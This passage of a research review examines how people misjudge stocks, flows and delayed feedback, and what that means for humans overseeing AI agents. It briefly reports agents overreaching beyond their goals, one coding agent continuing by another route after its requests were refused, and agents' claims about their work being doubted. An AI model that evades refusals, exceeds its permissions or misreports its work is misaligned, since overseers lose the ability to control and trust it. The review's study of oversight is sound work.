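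Cutting the amount of data by 60% didn't help much, so people probably weren't overwhelmed by it. Trouble reading graphs doesn't seem to explain the errors either, because people given a table or a paragraph of text were no better at judging the stock and were worse at finding the busiest minutes. The bar graph may have helped, though. The gap of 17 percentage points between groups of 63 and 64 people could be chance, but with a gap that large, the results only weakly support the claim that the display makes no difference.

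The test of context is even weaker. It replaced the shoppers with water in a bathtub or the distance between two cars, to see whether people understood accumulation better in a familiar setting. Each group had 13 to 18 students, so only a very large benefit would have shown up.

To test whether motivation mattered, the researchers told 32 students that they could leave as soon as all their answers were right, and otherwise had to stay for an hour. The students were told which answers were wrong and could try again. Many did not believe the feedback. By their third attempt, about half had correctly answered each question about the stock, which was the number of people in the store, but nearly a fifth never worked out when the store was fullest. Some of the improvement may have come from elimination, because only a few points on the graph look like plausible answers.

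In the warm-up exercise, 37 students saw a store that started empty, with ten people entering and five leaving every minute, and wrote down how many people were inside in each of five minutes. The correct answer is 5, 10, 15, 20, 25. Eighteen students got it wrong, and most of those wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5. A few may have misread the question, but none of the 18 could then say when the store in the main task was fullest, compared with 53% of the 19 who got the warm-up right.

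In the last experiment, 282 MIT graduate students each graphed the number of people in the store for one of eight pairs of inflows and outflows. The right general shape was drawn by 54% of them, with a high of 83% when both flows were constant and a low of 19% when the inflow followed an S-shaped curve. Among the wrong drawings, 71% copied the shape of the inflow or the net inflow. One pair had a constant outflow and an inflow that rose steadily above it, so the number of people should have climbed faster and faster. More than half of the students given this pair drew the wrong shape, and nearly all of those drew a straight line. People who make this mistake with a backlog would see that it was growing but not that the growth was speeding up.

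### Is the task to blame?

Hämäläinen, Luoma and Saarinen, in *On the importance of behavioral operational research*, argue that the department store task misleads people who understand accumulation. The opening questions about the busiest minutes prompt people to look for peaks, and the jagged lines make the peaks stand out. A box marked "can't be determined" suggests that some questions have no answer. The question about the emptiest moment is hard enough to make people doubt their other answers.

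Researchers tried several rewritten versions of the store task on students in Helsinki. One version had smoother lines, left out the box and the questions about the busiest minutes, and began by asking when the number of people in the store rose and when it fell. Of the 32 students who took this version, 88% knew when the store was fullest and 72% knew when it was emptiest. Among 37 classmates who took the original, the figures were 41% and 24%. Another class of 63 did as well on a version that restored the jagged lines, but no one in that class took the original for comparison.

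These improvements are large and hard to reconcile with the idea that most educated people don't understand accumulation. But the results from a third version undermine Hämäläinen and colleagues' explanation for them. That version also left out the box and the questions about the busiest minutes, and differed from the version with jagged lines mainly in splitting the opening question into one about when the number rose and another about when it fell. Of the 113 students who took it, 58% knew when the store was fullest, compared with 57% of the 106 who took the original, so removing the misleading cues was evidently not enough to improve performance.

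In that group, 75% correctly said when the number of people rose. So at least one in six students knew when the store was filling up but could not say when it was fullest. The single opening question may have worked better because people answering it look for one turning point, which is the answer to the next question.

The remaining versions had mixed results. Asking students to explain their reasoning in writing raised the share who knew when the store was fullest from 44% to 70%. Dropping the question about the emptiest moment raised it to 69%. Making both changes raised it to only 55%, which was not reliably better than the original. Each group had about 50 students, so chance probably explains some of the differences between versions.

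*Graphical features of flow behavior and the stock and flow failure*, by Gonzalez, Qi and colleagues (2017), tests the part of the objection about graphs. They drew 18 versions of the department store graph, varying where the lines crossed and how much the two areas differed. The 957 people they recruited online first judged which area was larger, and were right about 98% of the time. They then answered the usual questions about one of the graphs. Only 18% could tell when the store was fullest, and 13% when it was emptiest. Neither the graph's design nor a person's skill at comparing areas predicted the answers.

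This is good evidence that inability to see the areas is not why people fail. It does not resolve the complaint about wording, because everyone got the original questions and the box. Gonzalez and colleagues accept that wording needs more study and cite an earlier experiment in which people made fewer errors when the questions drew attention to the overall trend.

Tasks without the suspect features provide better evidence against the objection. The warm-up exercise had no box or jagged lines, and the drawing task had no questions about peaks, yet nearly half of the students failed each one. *Valence Matters in Judgments of Stock Accumulation in Blood Glucose Control* (Gonzalez, Sanchez-Segura and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which the failure persisted when people had to pour real water through a funnel into a beaker.

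Researchers asked people how to make a growing amount of money level off. The correct answer was to cut the inflow until it matched the outflow, and people did this more accurately when the money was a debt than when it was savings. A likely explanation is that people want to reduce whatever feeds a debt and increase whatever feeds their savings, so their impulse about debt happened to match the correct answer.

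People do make this error, but how often depends heavily on how the question is asked, and no single failure rate from these studies applies to people overseeing AI agents. A manager shown the weekly count of flawed changes faces much the same task as the students who did badly. If the manager instead has to say each week whether more flaws are being added than removed, the task is closer to the one that up to 89% of the Helsinki students got right.

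### Does understanding accumulation help people manage a stock?

Dutt and Gonzalez had people control a simulated water tank for 100 rounds instead of reading a graph. The players could see the water level on the screen and were offered a bonus for keeping it close to four gallons. The inflow, which they couldn't control, rose steadily from about two gallons a round to ten for half of the 32 players and fell from ten to about two for the rest. Total inflow was the same for both groups, but over the first 50 rounds the tank held an average of 4.4 gallons when the inflow was rising and 7.6 when it was falling.

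Players in Dutt and Gonzalez's second experiment probably struggled with a falling inflow because the tank began filling fast before they knew what to expect. Dutt and Gonzalez conclude that people find a falling inflow harder to handle, but the inflow stayed between about 8.5 and ten gallons for the first half, when players had trouble, and dropped quickly only towards the end. Players had no trouble that stood out in the second half. In both experiments, people who could see the stock and the result of each decision learned to control the stock.

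Cronin and colleagues assume that people need to understand accumulation to make good decisions about changing systems. Strohhecker tested this assumption in a pilot study, *Does a Better Understanding of Accumulation Indeed Predict a Higher Performance*, in which business students managed a shop's stock of television sets for 25 weeks. Orders took four weeks to arrive, and a draw of playing cards decided each week's demand. The students then took a paper test on accumulation, which included a version of the department store task.

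The students got about 55% of the test right on average. Among the 25 with usable results, those with higher test scores did slightly worse in the game (a rank correlation of −0.21), but a correlation that weak could easily be due to chance (p = 0.32). Seven students did poorly on the test and extremely well in the game. The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit from understanding accumulation, but a strong benefit should have shown up.

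The follow-up, Strohhecker's *Illuminating the Logic of Stock Management Failure*, used a harder game in which students earned money according to their results. Each student ran production at a pump factory for 26 weeks, and late deliveries drove customers away. Of the 72 who completed a usable game, 33 ended with higher costs than they would have had by producing whatever customers ordered each week. Students with better test scores had lower costs this time, but the scores accounted for only about 10% of the differences in costs between students.

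Even that link may have little to do with understanding accumulation. Among the 63 students for whom Strohhecker had intelligence scores and course grades, controlling for both shrank the link between test scores and costs to about a third of its size, and it was no longer statistically significant. But if intelligent people manage stocks better partly because they understand accumulation, controlling for intelligence understates the benefit of that understanding.

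Strohhecker and Leyer (2019), in *How stock-flow failure and general cognitive ability impact performance*, found that general cognitive ability improved people's control of a system both directly and by improving their reasoning about stocks and flows. Its total effect was larger than that of the reasoning alone. They advise companies to test for stock-flow thinking when hiring managers, but to put more weight on general ability and somewhat less on courses that teach accumulation. *Intelligence and (Mis)Understanding of Accumulation as Explaining Factors of Stock Management Failures* reports that the factors it studied explained only about 17% of the differences in performance, and concludes that earlier work overstated the importance of understanding accumulation.

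The link may be weak partly because the games demanded other skills. Players had to remember orders that were still on their way, which the paper test did not measure. They also had less need to work out the stock, because they could read it off a sheet or a screen every week. An overseer can do the same with a queue of unreviewed changes, but has to estimate the number of latent flaws, which nobody has found yet, from how fast they arrive and how fast people fix them. That is closer to the department store task than to either game, so Strohhecker's results may understate how much the error matters when the stock is hidden.

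## Can people learn from results that arrive late?

Practice should correct at least some of these errors. A player who orders too much beer sees the surplus pile up and can order less next time, provided the player realises which orders caused it. Working that out is a credit assignment problem, which developers also face when they train AI agents. Delay makes the problem harder because people keep acting while they wait, so when a result arrives, their latest action is rarely the one that caused it.

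Suppose an overseer chooses each week whether a coding agent works on quick fixes or on automatic tests, which catch mistakes in later work. A week of quick fixes is worth 10 points that week. A week of tests is worth 6 points that week and 9 more four weeks later, or 15 in all. The overseer, who doesn't know any of this, tries tests for three weeks and then switches to quick fixes.

| Week | Agent works on | Points from this week's work | Points from earlier tests | Total the overseer sees |
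|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tests | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | Tests | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | Tests | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | Quick fixes | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | Quick fixes | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| 6 | Quick fixes | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| 7 | Quick fixes | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| 8 | Quick fixes | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Judging by the totals, quick fixes earn 15.4 points a week and tests only 6, but the true values are 10 and 15. The benefits of the tests arrived after the overseer had switched to quick fixes, so they were counted toward quick fixes. The overseer now has no reason to return to tests, and so never sees the evidence that would correct the mistake. Two more weeks of tests would have shown the total rising to 15.

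### Early results count for too much

The overseer in this example did not know that more points were coming. In *Delayed reward information is underweighted in reinforcement learning with dispersed feedback*, Cotet, Poensgen and Krajbich (2026) studied people who received some information about the rewards from their choices immediately and some later. The researchers paid all the rewards at the end of the study, so people had no reason to favour the early information. They still gave it too much weight, and the bias grew as the experiment went on.

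The bias also appeared when people learned by watching someone else's choices, which is closer to what an overseer does. Eye-tracking gave mixed evidence that people looked more at the immediate information, and those who did were not more biased. So making late results easier to see might not be enough to get people to use them, though the experiment did not test different displays.

### Giving up on the better option

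In *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies*, Rahmandad and Gary (2023) put members of the public and experienced managers in charge of a simulated service firm, where they faced a choice much like the one between fixes and tests. A conference version, *Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance*, describes an experiment with 249 people from an online job marketplace who had all passed a strict test of attention and understanding.

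Each quarter, the participants decided how much to pay staff and how to organise the work. Two combinations did well. The "Low Road" kept labour cheap and tasks simple. The "High Road" used better-paid staff with more complex jobs. It was 50% more profitable in the long run but cost money at first. After four practice rounds of 24 quarters each, the participants chose the strategy they thought would earn the most over the long term.

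Participants who faced long delays between decisions and consequences ended up closer to the Low Road and earned less than those who faced short delays. Random noise in the profits also hurt performance, but only when delays were short. Delay, noise and personal characteristics such as age and education together explained only about 3 to 7% of the differences between participants, so delay shifted the average but did not determine what any one person would do. The paper doesn't give the lengths of the delays, so it is hard to say how long an overseer could wait before seeing the same effect.

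Rahmandad and Gary found that long delays also drew managers towards quick returns, despite their experience. Compared with the public, managers were more confident in their initial beliefs and did worse when the firm did not work as they expected. Experienced engineers might have the same trouble with an agent that fails in ways their human colleagues don't, but the experiments did not involve AI agents.

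People might do badly at such tasks because they reason poorly. Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman, in *Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback*, checked whether better reasoning would help by simulating the learners as well as the task. In their model, a plant manager divides 100 units of workers' time between three activities, such as production, maintenance and process improvement. Output depends on the split:

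output = A₁^(1/2) × A₂^(1/3) × A₃^(1/6)

Each A is the time spent on one activity. The best split gives half the time to the first activity, a third to the second and a sixth to the third. The formula never changes and has only one peak, so the task is about as easy as a problem of this kind can be.

The researchers programmed four learners. The simplest put more time into whatever had worked before. Another tried small changes and kept those that raised output. A third tracked which activities rose and fell with output. The most sophisticated used the correct formula and only had to estimate its exponents from all past results. When every activity affected output immediately, all four averaged between 94% and 100% of the best possible output by the end of 240 periods.

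The researchers then delayed the effect of the most important activity by up to 16 periods, while the learners still treated it as immediate. As the delay grew, the average output of all four learners fell below 74.5% of the best possible, the level a manager would reach on average by picking a split at random and never changing it. In many runs, the learners had settled on a poor split and nearly stopped experimenting, because the program reduced experimentation when recent experiments brought no improvement.

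Rahmandad and colleagues explain how a real manager could get stuck in the same way. The manager starts an improvement programme, expecting results in three months when it takes a year. After three months, output is still down because workers have been spending time on the programme. The manager moves them back to production and output rises, so cutting improvement work seems to help. Further cuts to improvement and maintenance eventually cause breakdowns. A change in either direction then looks worse, and the manager takes the current balance for the best one because the production figures don't show how much higher output could be.

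Repenning and Sterman's fieldwork at a manufacturing company prompted the model. They found managers who had concluded from experience that process improvement didn't work and that their workers were lazy, even where neither was true.

### What practice teaches

*Boom, bust, and failures to learn in experimental markets* (Paich and Sterman, 1992) tested learning under much better conditions than most jobs offer. The 122 participants, mostly business students at MIT, each launched a new product in five simulated markets, one after another, with each market lasting 40 quarters, or ten years. Every quarter, they set a price and a target for production capacity, and capacity took an average of a year to adjust to the target. They saw complete and accurate results after each decision, could take as long as they liked, and earned course credit for their profits.

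Sales grew by word of mouth until most potential customers had bought the product, then fell to the level needed to replace worn-out units. Paich and Sterman varied the strength of word of mouth and how often customers replaced the product. Strong word of mouth and rare replacement produced a steep boom followed by a deep bust. The students' own decisions made the swing worse, because low prices and fast expansion used up the pool of potential customers sooner.

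One student kept a log of a first attempt under the hardest conditions and called the experience humiliating. The student raised the capacity target to 500,000 units and vowed never to add more, but then raised it to 1 million and 1.5 million, making the same vow each time, before raising it to 5 million. Orders peaked at about 2.7 million a quarter, then collapsed while new capacity was still arriving. The student's cumulative losses reached $475 million.

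Paich and Sterman compared the students with a simple rule that forecast sales by extending the latest growth rate, aimed for half the market and set prices 25% above costs. The rule made no allowance for the market filling up. In their first market, the students earned on average only 13% of what the rule earned, and by the fifth they earned 63%. Only 17% of the students beat the rule in the fifth market, and the students' average profits were no higher than in the fourth.

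Paich and Sterman wanted to know what the students had learned, so they distinguished between learning the surface features of a task and learning its structure. Remembering that demand reached about two million units last time is an example of surface learning. A student who realises that faster growth uses up the market sooner has learned something about structure, which would also apply to a market of a different size.

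Surface knowledge should raise profits about equally in all the markets. Understanding structure should help most where word of mouth is strong and replacement is rare, which would narrow the gap between hard and easy markets. Over all attempts, students averaged a profit of $605 million in the easiest market, where the rule made $922 million, and a loss of $121 million in the hardest, where the rule made $229 million. Paich and Sterman found no sign that practice narrowed the gap between markets. Profits varied so much between students that a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed, but the students' decisions also suggest that they had learned little about structure.

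Paich and Sterman estimated from each student's decisions how strongly the student's capacity target responded to current demand. In the first market, a 10% rise in demand raised the target by about 5%. By the fifth, the same rise raised it by only about 3%, because students relied more on the demand they remembered from earlier markets. They became somewhat more responsive to backlogs and slightly more responsive to growth. Their pricing didn't improve, and most kept charging low prices for products they couldn't deliver.

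Paich and Sterman call this a "ballistic" strategy because the students took aim at the start and corrected little afterwards. One student raised capacity to about two million units at the start of the final market and kept it there until quarter 30, although orders passed five million. Relying on memory worked fairly well because the potential market was the same size every time, and Paich and Sterman expect it to work much less well in real markets, which differ more. By analogy, an overseer who has learned that a certain agent's mistakes usually appear within two days has learned a superficial pattern, which may no longer hold when the model or the task changes.

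### Why practice worked in the beer game

Fu and Gonzalez reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Learning in Dynamic Decision Making*. They had 20 people play the beer game 20 times each as the distributor, with a computer playing the other three positions. The average cost of a game fell from 372 in the first to 153 in the eleventh and 91 in the twentieth. The paper gives two different test statistics for the same comparison, which calls for some caution, but a fall of three-quarters is unlikely to be due to chance.

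Half of the players thought aloud during those three games. Their references to the supply line rose from an average of 2.1 in the first game to 6.6 in the last, while references to their own stock or backlog fell from 16.9 to 5.3. Players almost never planned ahead at first, but commonly did by the end.

In a second experiment, another 20 people saw only the information that mattered to their decision, without the costs, stocks and orders of the other positions. Their costs in the first game averaged 218. Their advantage over the first group had disappeared by about the tenth game, probably because the first group had learned by then what to ignore.

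| | Paich and Sterman | Fu and Gonzalez |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | 5 markets, about 190 rounds of decisions | 20 games, 1,040 orders |
| Usual delay | About 4 quarters out of 40 | 3 weeks out of 52 |
| Could players affect demand? | Yes | No |
| What changed between attempts? | Strength of word of mouth, rate of replacement | Timing of changes in demand, by up to two weeks |
| Average improvement | From 13% to 63% of the simple rule's profits | Costs down by about three-quarters |

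Average performance improved in both studies, so their results conflict less than their conclusions do. Fu and Gonzalez take the improvement as evidence against the view that people lack the mental ability to deal with changing systems. But Paich and Sterman's students did not get better at coping with different systems, and Fu and Gonzalez could not tell whether their own players would have coped, because they never varied the delay or the strength of any feedback.

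Some of what the beer players learned was probably the order in which demand changed, which was the same in every game. Demand started at four cases, rose to eight, fell to four and then two, and returned to four. Fu and Gonzalez varied the timing so that players couldn't memorise the exact weeks, but players could still memorise the sequence. Their example of planning ahead is a player who knows that demand will rise in a few weeks. Players' growing attention to the supply line is better evidence that they learned how the supply chain works, because it would help them whatever customers ordered. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the saving came from each kind of learning.

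The beer players also had an easier system to learn. The computer passed on orders without inflating them, so a player's mistakes could not cause a surge in demand later. In Paich and Sterman's markets, by contrast, a price cut or an expansion changed how many customers were left to win later. The beer players had four times as many attempts and kept improving after the tenth. Fifteen more markets might have helped the business students too, although their profits had already stopped rising.

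Few overseers will get that much practice. If a task's consequences take a month to appear, an overseer who waits for each result before trying again would need more than a year and a half to make 20 attempts. The agent would probably have changed several times by then.

### Knowing how long to wait

In all these tasks, people had to make decisions as well as work out what caused what. Psychologists have also studied causal judgment on its own, often with a single possible cause and a single effect. *Causal learning with delays up to 21 hours* (Zhang and Rottman, 2023) reviews this work, which began with delays of a few seconds. In a 1989 experiment by Shanks, Pearson and Dickinson, people judged that an action had less influence on an outcome when the outcome came more than about four seconds later.

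Later experiments suggested that the delay itself was only part of the problem. Zhang and Rottman (2021), in a conference version of their paper, describe one by Buehner and McGregor in which people released a ball into a chute and a light came on, supposedly when the ball reached the end. People with a gently sloping chute expected a longer wait than people with a steep one. Those with the gentle slope were more convinced that releasing the ball turned on the light when the light came on late than when it came on too soon.

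People can match a delayed result to the right action if they know how long to wait for it. During a long gap, something else may produce the same effect, and a person who expects an immediate result will connect the wrong events or conclude that the action did nothing.

Zhang and Rottman extended the gap to most of a day. For 16 days, 200 people used their phones to visit a website that showed whether they had taken an imaginary medicine that day. The site showed whether they had pain either immediately or about 3, 9 or 21 hours later. In one version, they had pain on six of the eight days with the medicine and two of the eight days without it. In the other, they had pain on two of the days with the medicine and six of the days without it.

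Longer gaps slowed learning, and people's predictions in the second half of the study were weaker when the gap was longer. But by the end, people in all four groups had worked out what the medicine did and judged its effect about equally well. The only hint of a lasting effect of delay was in their memory of how often each combination had occurred.

Simulated learners also do much better when they assume the correct delay. In *Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning* (2009), the published version of the plant-manager study, Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman report that all four learners reliably found the best split when they assessed the delay correctly. In the earlier version, across 3,000 runs with varied settings, each period of error in the assumed delay lowered the final output by 0.7 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the learner. With that error held constant, a longer delay clearly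 reduced output for only one of the four.

A manager who knows that results take three months can work out what would have been better three months ago, but may have changed course several times since. This may partly explain why knowing the delay did not help people in Heineken's temperature experiment. They had to keep making adjustments while earlier ones were still taking effect, whereas the people with the imaginary medicine only had to watch and predict.

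They also had only one possible cause to consider, and the result always came at a set time. Late harm from an agent rarely meets both conditions. Zhang and Rottman cite experiments by Greville and Buehner in which people saw a weaker link between cause and effect when the delay varied, even if its average length stayed the same. In a study by Rottman and Willett, people saw one set of events a day and judged two possible causes. They learned about the stronger cause but could not separate the effect of the weaker one, though they did not do significantly worse than people who saw the same events in quick succession.

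An overseer who knows that accounting errors usually surface at the end of the month can look for them then, starting with that month's changes. If the agent made several hundred changes that month, the overseer still has to work out which one caused the error.

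## Do the laboratory findings apply to people overseeing AI agents?

In the experiments so far, people ran factories, fought fires or sold beer. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, came closest to testing the same problem with AI. They had 26 people command a naval battle with two AI advisers and looked at what the players changed after a loss.

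### A naval game with two AI advisers

Each player had an aircraft carrier and five aircraft, and faced an enemy carrier with its own aircraft. Two advisers suggested how many aircraft to send, DefenseAI to protect the player's carrier and OffenseAI to attack the enemy's. Players made a decision once a minute for up to seven minutes and had 30 seconds for each. Each aircraft could fly once, for only two minutes, so players who launched all five early had none left for later.

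After two practice games, everyone played six games that counted. A box at the end of each game showed the final score, which compared the damage to the two carriers. Negative scores appeared as zero.

The advice was flawed. DefenseAI tended to send out several defenders at once as soon as enemy aircraft arrived, but players scored higher when they waited and launched defenders gradually. The timing of attacks made less difference to the score. A player who understood why they had lost would therefore have changed the defence first.

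Parakh and Feigh sorted the games by how players divided their aircraft between attack and defence and when they launched them, then compared each game with the same player's next one. After bad games, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late, even when their defensive strategy stayed the same. They did this much less after good games, and the effect of the result on attack timing was statistically significant (p = 0.002). Heavy losses also made players' overall strategy more cautious than big wins did (p = 0.043), but milder losses and wins did not differ reliably in their effect (p = 0.135). Parakh and Feigh conclude that the players blamed the wrong decisions.

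The evidence that players delayed their attacks is stronger than the evidence that they neglected their defence. The main analysis of attack timing excluded every pair of games in which the player's overall strategy had changed, so it could not show how often players corrected their defence. In a second analysis that included moderate changes in defence, attack timing again depended on the last result (p = 0.005). Some players who had defended the way DefenseAI advised did change strategy after bad games, and as a group they did so more often than the most cautious players (p = 0.011). The regressions behind this comparison appear to count switches without adjusting for how many chances players had to switch.

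The delayed attacks might also have other explanations. Each hard game was followed by an easier one and each easy game by a harder one, and players could see how many enemy aircraft they faced, so some of the changes may have been responses to the new game. Holding aircraft back is also a sensible way to keep more defenders for later, so a player who did this may have understood that the defence had failed.

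Parakh and Feigh inferred what players blamed from the players' next actions. After each game, they asked players whether either adviser had been wrong, but they did not analyse the answers. Their standard for correct play came partly from games the AI had played without a person. A player who chose differently would have faced a different situation and received different advice.

The experiment can't show that delay caused any of the mistakes, because no group received immediate feedback for comparison. The delay was also short, since a game lasted seven minutes at most, and the screen showed a running score throughout. Harm from an agent can take weeks to appear, and an overseer may have no running score.

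*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared people with and without feedback. Participants answered 30 difficult questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. The researchers had instructed the adviser to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, a consistently right adviser persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. People started out trusting the adviser and became more sceptical only when they saw evidence of mistakes. The experiment did not test delayed feedback, so it does not show how much delay people can tolerate. But if an agent's mistakes take a month to surface, its overseer gets no feedback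 on them during that month and may go on trusting the agent.

### From the stockroom to the agent

Sterman designed the ordering rule from the beer game for any task in which a person tries to keep a stock near a target but can change only the flows into and out of it. His examples range from adjusting a shower's temperature to managing a country's money supply. Overseeing an agent has similar parts.

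| Part | Inventory manager | Overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | Beer on hand | Latent flaws |
| Target | The stock the manager wants to hold | The number of latent flaws the overseer will tolerate |
| Order | Beer ordered this week | A new restriction, such as an extra approval or narrower permissions |
| Supply line | Beer ordered but not yet delivered | Corrections that have not yet reduced the visible harm |
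| Sign of trouble | Unfilled orders | Late harms |

An order adds to the stock of beer, while a restriction reduces the stock of latent flaws, but in both cases the person has to wait to see the effect.

Suppose a new agent makes 12 flawed changes a week, and each one causes visible harm three weeks later. The overseer will accept eight harms a week. Each restriction prevents two flawed changes a week, so two restrictions are enough. The overseer adds a restriction after every week with more than eight harms and lifts one after every week with fewer.

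| Week | Restrictions in force | New flawed changes | Latent flaws at end of week | Harms that appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 12 | 36 | 12 |
| 6 | 2 | 8 | 30 | 12 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 18 | 10 |
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 12 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| 14 | 1 | 10 | 24 | 4 |
| 16 | 0 | 12 | 34 | 8 |
| 18 | 1 | 10 | 34 | 12 |

By week 6, the overseer has added two restrictions, which are enough. But harms from the first weeks are still appearing, so the overseer adds three more. In week 12, few harms appear because the agent was tightly restricted in week 9, and the overseer keeps lifting restrictions while latent flaws build up again. An overseer who took the first two restrictions into account would have stopped there and waited, and harms would have settled at eight a week from week 9.

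Delay neglect means acting as if effects that are not yet visible do not exist. If overseers are prone to it, they will probably tighten control too much after an incident and relax it too soon once incidents stop. Nobody has tested this prediction on people overseeing AI agents.

Interviews and surveys suggest that people tighten and relax their oversight of agents, but not that they do so at the wrong time. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, who set limits on agents in advance based on failures they had imagined or already encountered. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. In the survey, 31.8% said they paid less attention after an agent had performed reliably several times. That could be a mistake or a reasonable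 response to a good agent, depending on how many latent flaws remained when they relaxed, which would have to be measured.

The comparison is also imperfect because surplus beer eventually sells, while a restriction stays in place until someone lifts it. An overseer who tightens too much might therefore leave the agent too restricted for months, instead of alternating between tight and loose control, unless the restrictions annoy people enough that they remove them.

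In the laboratory, beer also arrives as ordered, whereas a restriction on an agent may not work. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals.

Requiring more approvals can also fail, because people may approve actions they shouldn't. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had people supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the day's goals required. Salerno and colleagues report that people who wrote their own rules in advance blocked less of this overreach than people who approved each action or left the review to an AI model. Most of the self-written rules told the agent to ask the user, and people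 explicitly approved most of the overreach. An overseer who assumes that every new restriction will eventually correct the problem may therefore do too little.

The laboratory findings apply best when an agent causes a steady stream of similar harms, such as flawed code that accumulates. They are of little use for understanding a single disaster such as Grigorev's deleted database, because there is no weekly count of harms for an overseer to respond to.

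### Logs, replays and colleagues

Overseers can investigate a failure much more thoroughly than beer game players can, because they can read a log of what the agent did. People also usually agree on whether a run failed. For *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students judged whether runs by three computer-using agents had succeeded. Two students judging the same run agreed 89% to 99% of the time, depending on the agent.

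Finding the step that caused the failure can be harder. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people labeled each failed run, using details of the failure and a model's suggestions. Agreement on the critical step was 91% for a set of customer service tasks but only 67% for a set of software engineering tasks. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), three people each spent 23 to 31 hours looking for the decisive mistakes in logs from teams of agents, and were unsure about 15 to 30% of their answers. All these people knew which run had failed, whereas someone who discovers a delayed harm may first have to work out which run it came from.

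*ReplayRCA* (2026) tests suspected causes more directly. An investigator replaces the agent's action at one step of a failed run, and the same agent then continues from there on its own. If it now completes the task, the original action probably contributed to the failure, although a single success could be luck. The benchmark uses AI models as investigators, but people could use the same method. Beer game players have no equivalent, because they can't go back and change an earlier order.

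Replays work when the investigator can restore the original conditions, as in the benchmark's simulated office for an online retailer. They are much less useful when the harm depended on how other people responded, because the investigator can't reproduce a month of customers' reactions.

People also don't always read the logs they have access to. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 67.0% of respondents said they checked an agent's reasoning, logs or sequence of actions, but 42.1% sometimes cut short or skipped their review of the reasoning because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers rarely watched agents in real time and only glanced at the logs when they did. This may be partly because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, so people might watch longer runs more closely.

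Overseers may have more time than the 30 seconds in the naval game, but deadlines greatly reduce that time. One interviewee with three hours to deliver software described generating it without reading anything, testing that it worked and shipping it. More time might not be enough, since players in Sterman's investment experiment had no time limit and still neglected the supply line.

Unlike beer game players, overseers can also ask a colleague what has already been done about a problem. In a large organisation, though, several people may respond to the same incident separately. For example, a security team might narrow the agent's permissions while a manager adds an approval step and a developer rewrites the instructions. If each knows only about their own correction, nobody sees the whole supply line, as happens among rival property developers. This is an inference, but control over agents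 is sometimes divided like this. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues used an agent that another team had set up, and believed that team had probably chosen the model.

### Judging someone else's actions

Beer game players know what they ordered, but an overseer has the harder task of understanding actions an agent took. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they understood agents' code less well than their own. One developer spent a long time on a change as small as a font size. Developers also felt that after asking an agent to fix a mistake, they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else.

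Beer game players were wrong to blame their customers, but an overseer who blames the agent will often be at least partly right. The danger is in blaming only the agent or only the person, because many accidents, like the loss of Grigorev's database, are the fault of more than one party. Parakh and Feigh cite an earlier study by Brailsford and colleagues in which people tended to share credit for good outcomes between humans and AI but to hold a single party responsible for bad ones.

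The agent also produces much of the evidence that the overseer relies on. In training, too, a model's answers can sway the people rating them. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 62.6% of respondents doubted whether agents were doing what they claimed. But developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews often treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of its work, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

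Both shortcuts can fail. For *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) created 500 changes that made software behave differently from its documentation but still pass its existing tests. One such change might make a program that scores answers accept similar wording when it should require an exact match. The study shows that an overseer who relies on existing tests can miss a latent flaw even when the evidence is in the code. It doesn't show how often agents introduce such flaws, because the researchers made the changes deliberately. In the beer game, by contrast, the pennies on the board are always an accurate count of the stock.

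### Does experience help?

Most participants in experiments on delay were students, so professionals might do better. *Results of Beer Game Trials Played by Natural Resource Managers versus Students* (Turner, Goodman and colleagues, 2020) compared 38 teams of mostly agricultural and conservation managers with six teams of mostly undergraduates. The managers typically had 10 to 40 years of experience in work with long delays. For example, changing hog production takes at least a year, and changing the beef supply takes about three years.

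The managers' experience did not seem to help. Their teams' costs averaged $4,988, compared with $3,623 for the students, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42). The average cost for all 44 teams was more than 23 times that of Sterman's computer. Sterman's players spent only ten times as much as the computer, but he discarded three-quarters of his games, while Turner and colleagues discarded fewer than a third.

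The managers were also slower to cut their orders. After their stocks had recovered, those who ran factories still ordered an average of 13.8 cases a week, compared with 5.2 for the students, even though customers were buying only eight. An overseer who did the same would keep adding restrictions after the harms had stopped. This suggests experienced people might relax too late, the opposite of what the simple mapping predicts.

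The comparison is weak because it included only six student teams. The managers were also about 22 years older on average, so the study cannot separate experience from age. Turner and colleagues suspect that older players stuck with large orders because these had got them out of trouble. None of the managers had long experience of the game itself, and practice at the same task did help Fu and Gonzalez's players. Someone who has written software for years may therefore still be poorly prepared to oversee agents. Several years of overseeing the same agent might be good preparation, provided the agent did not change during that time.

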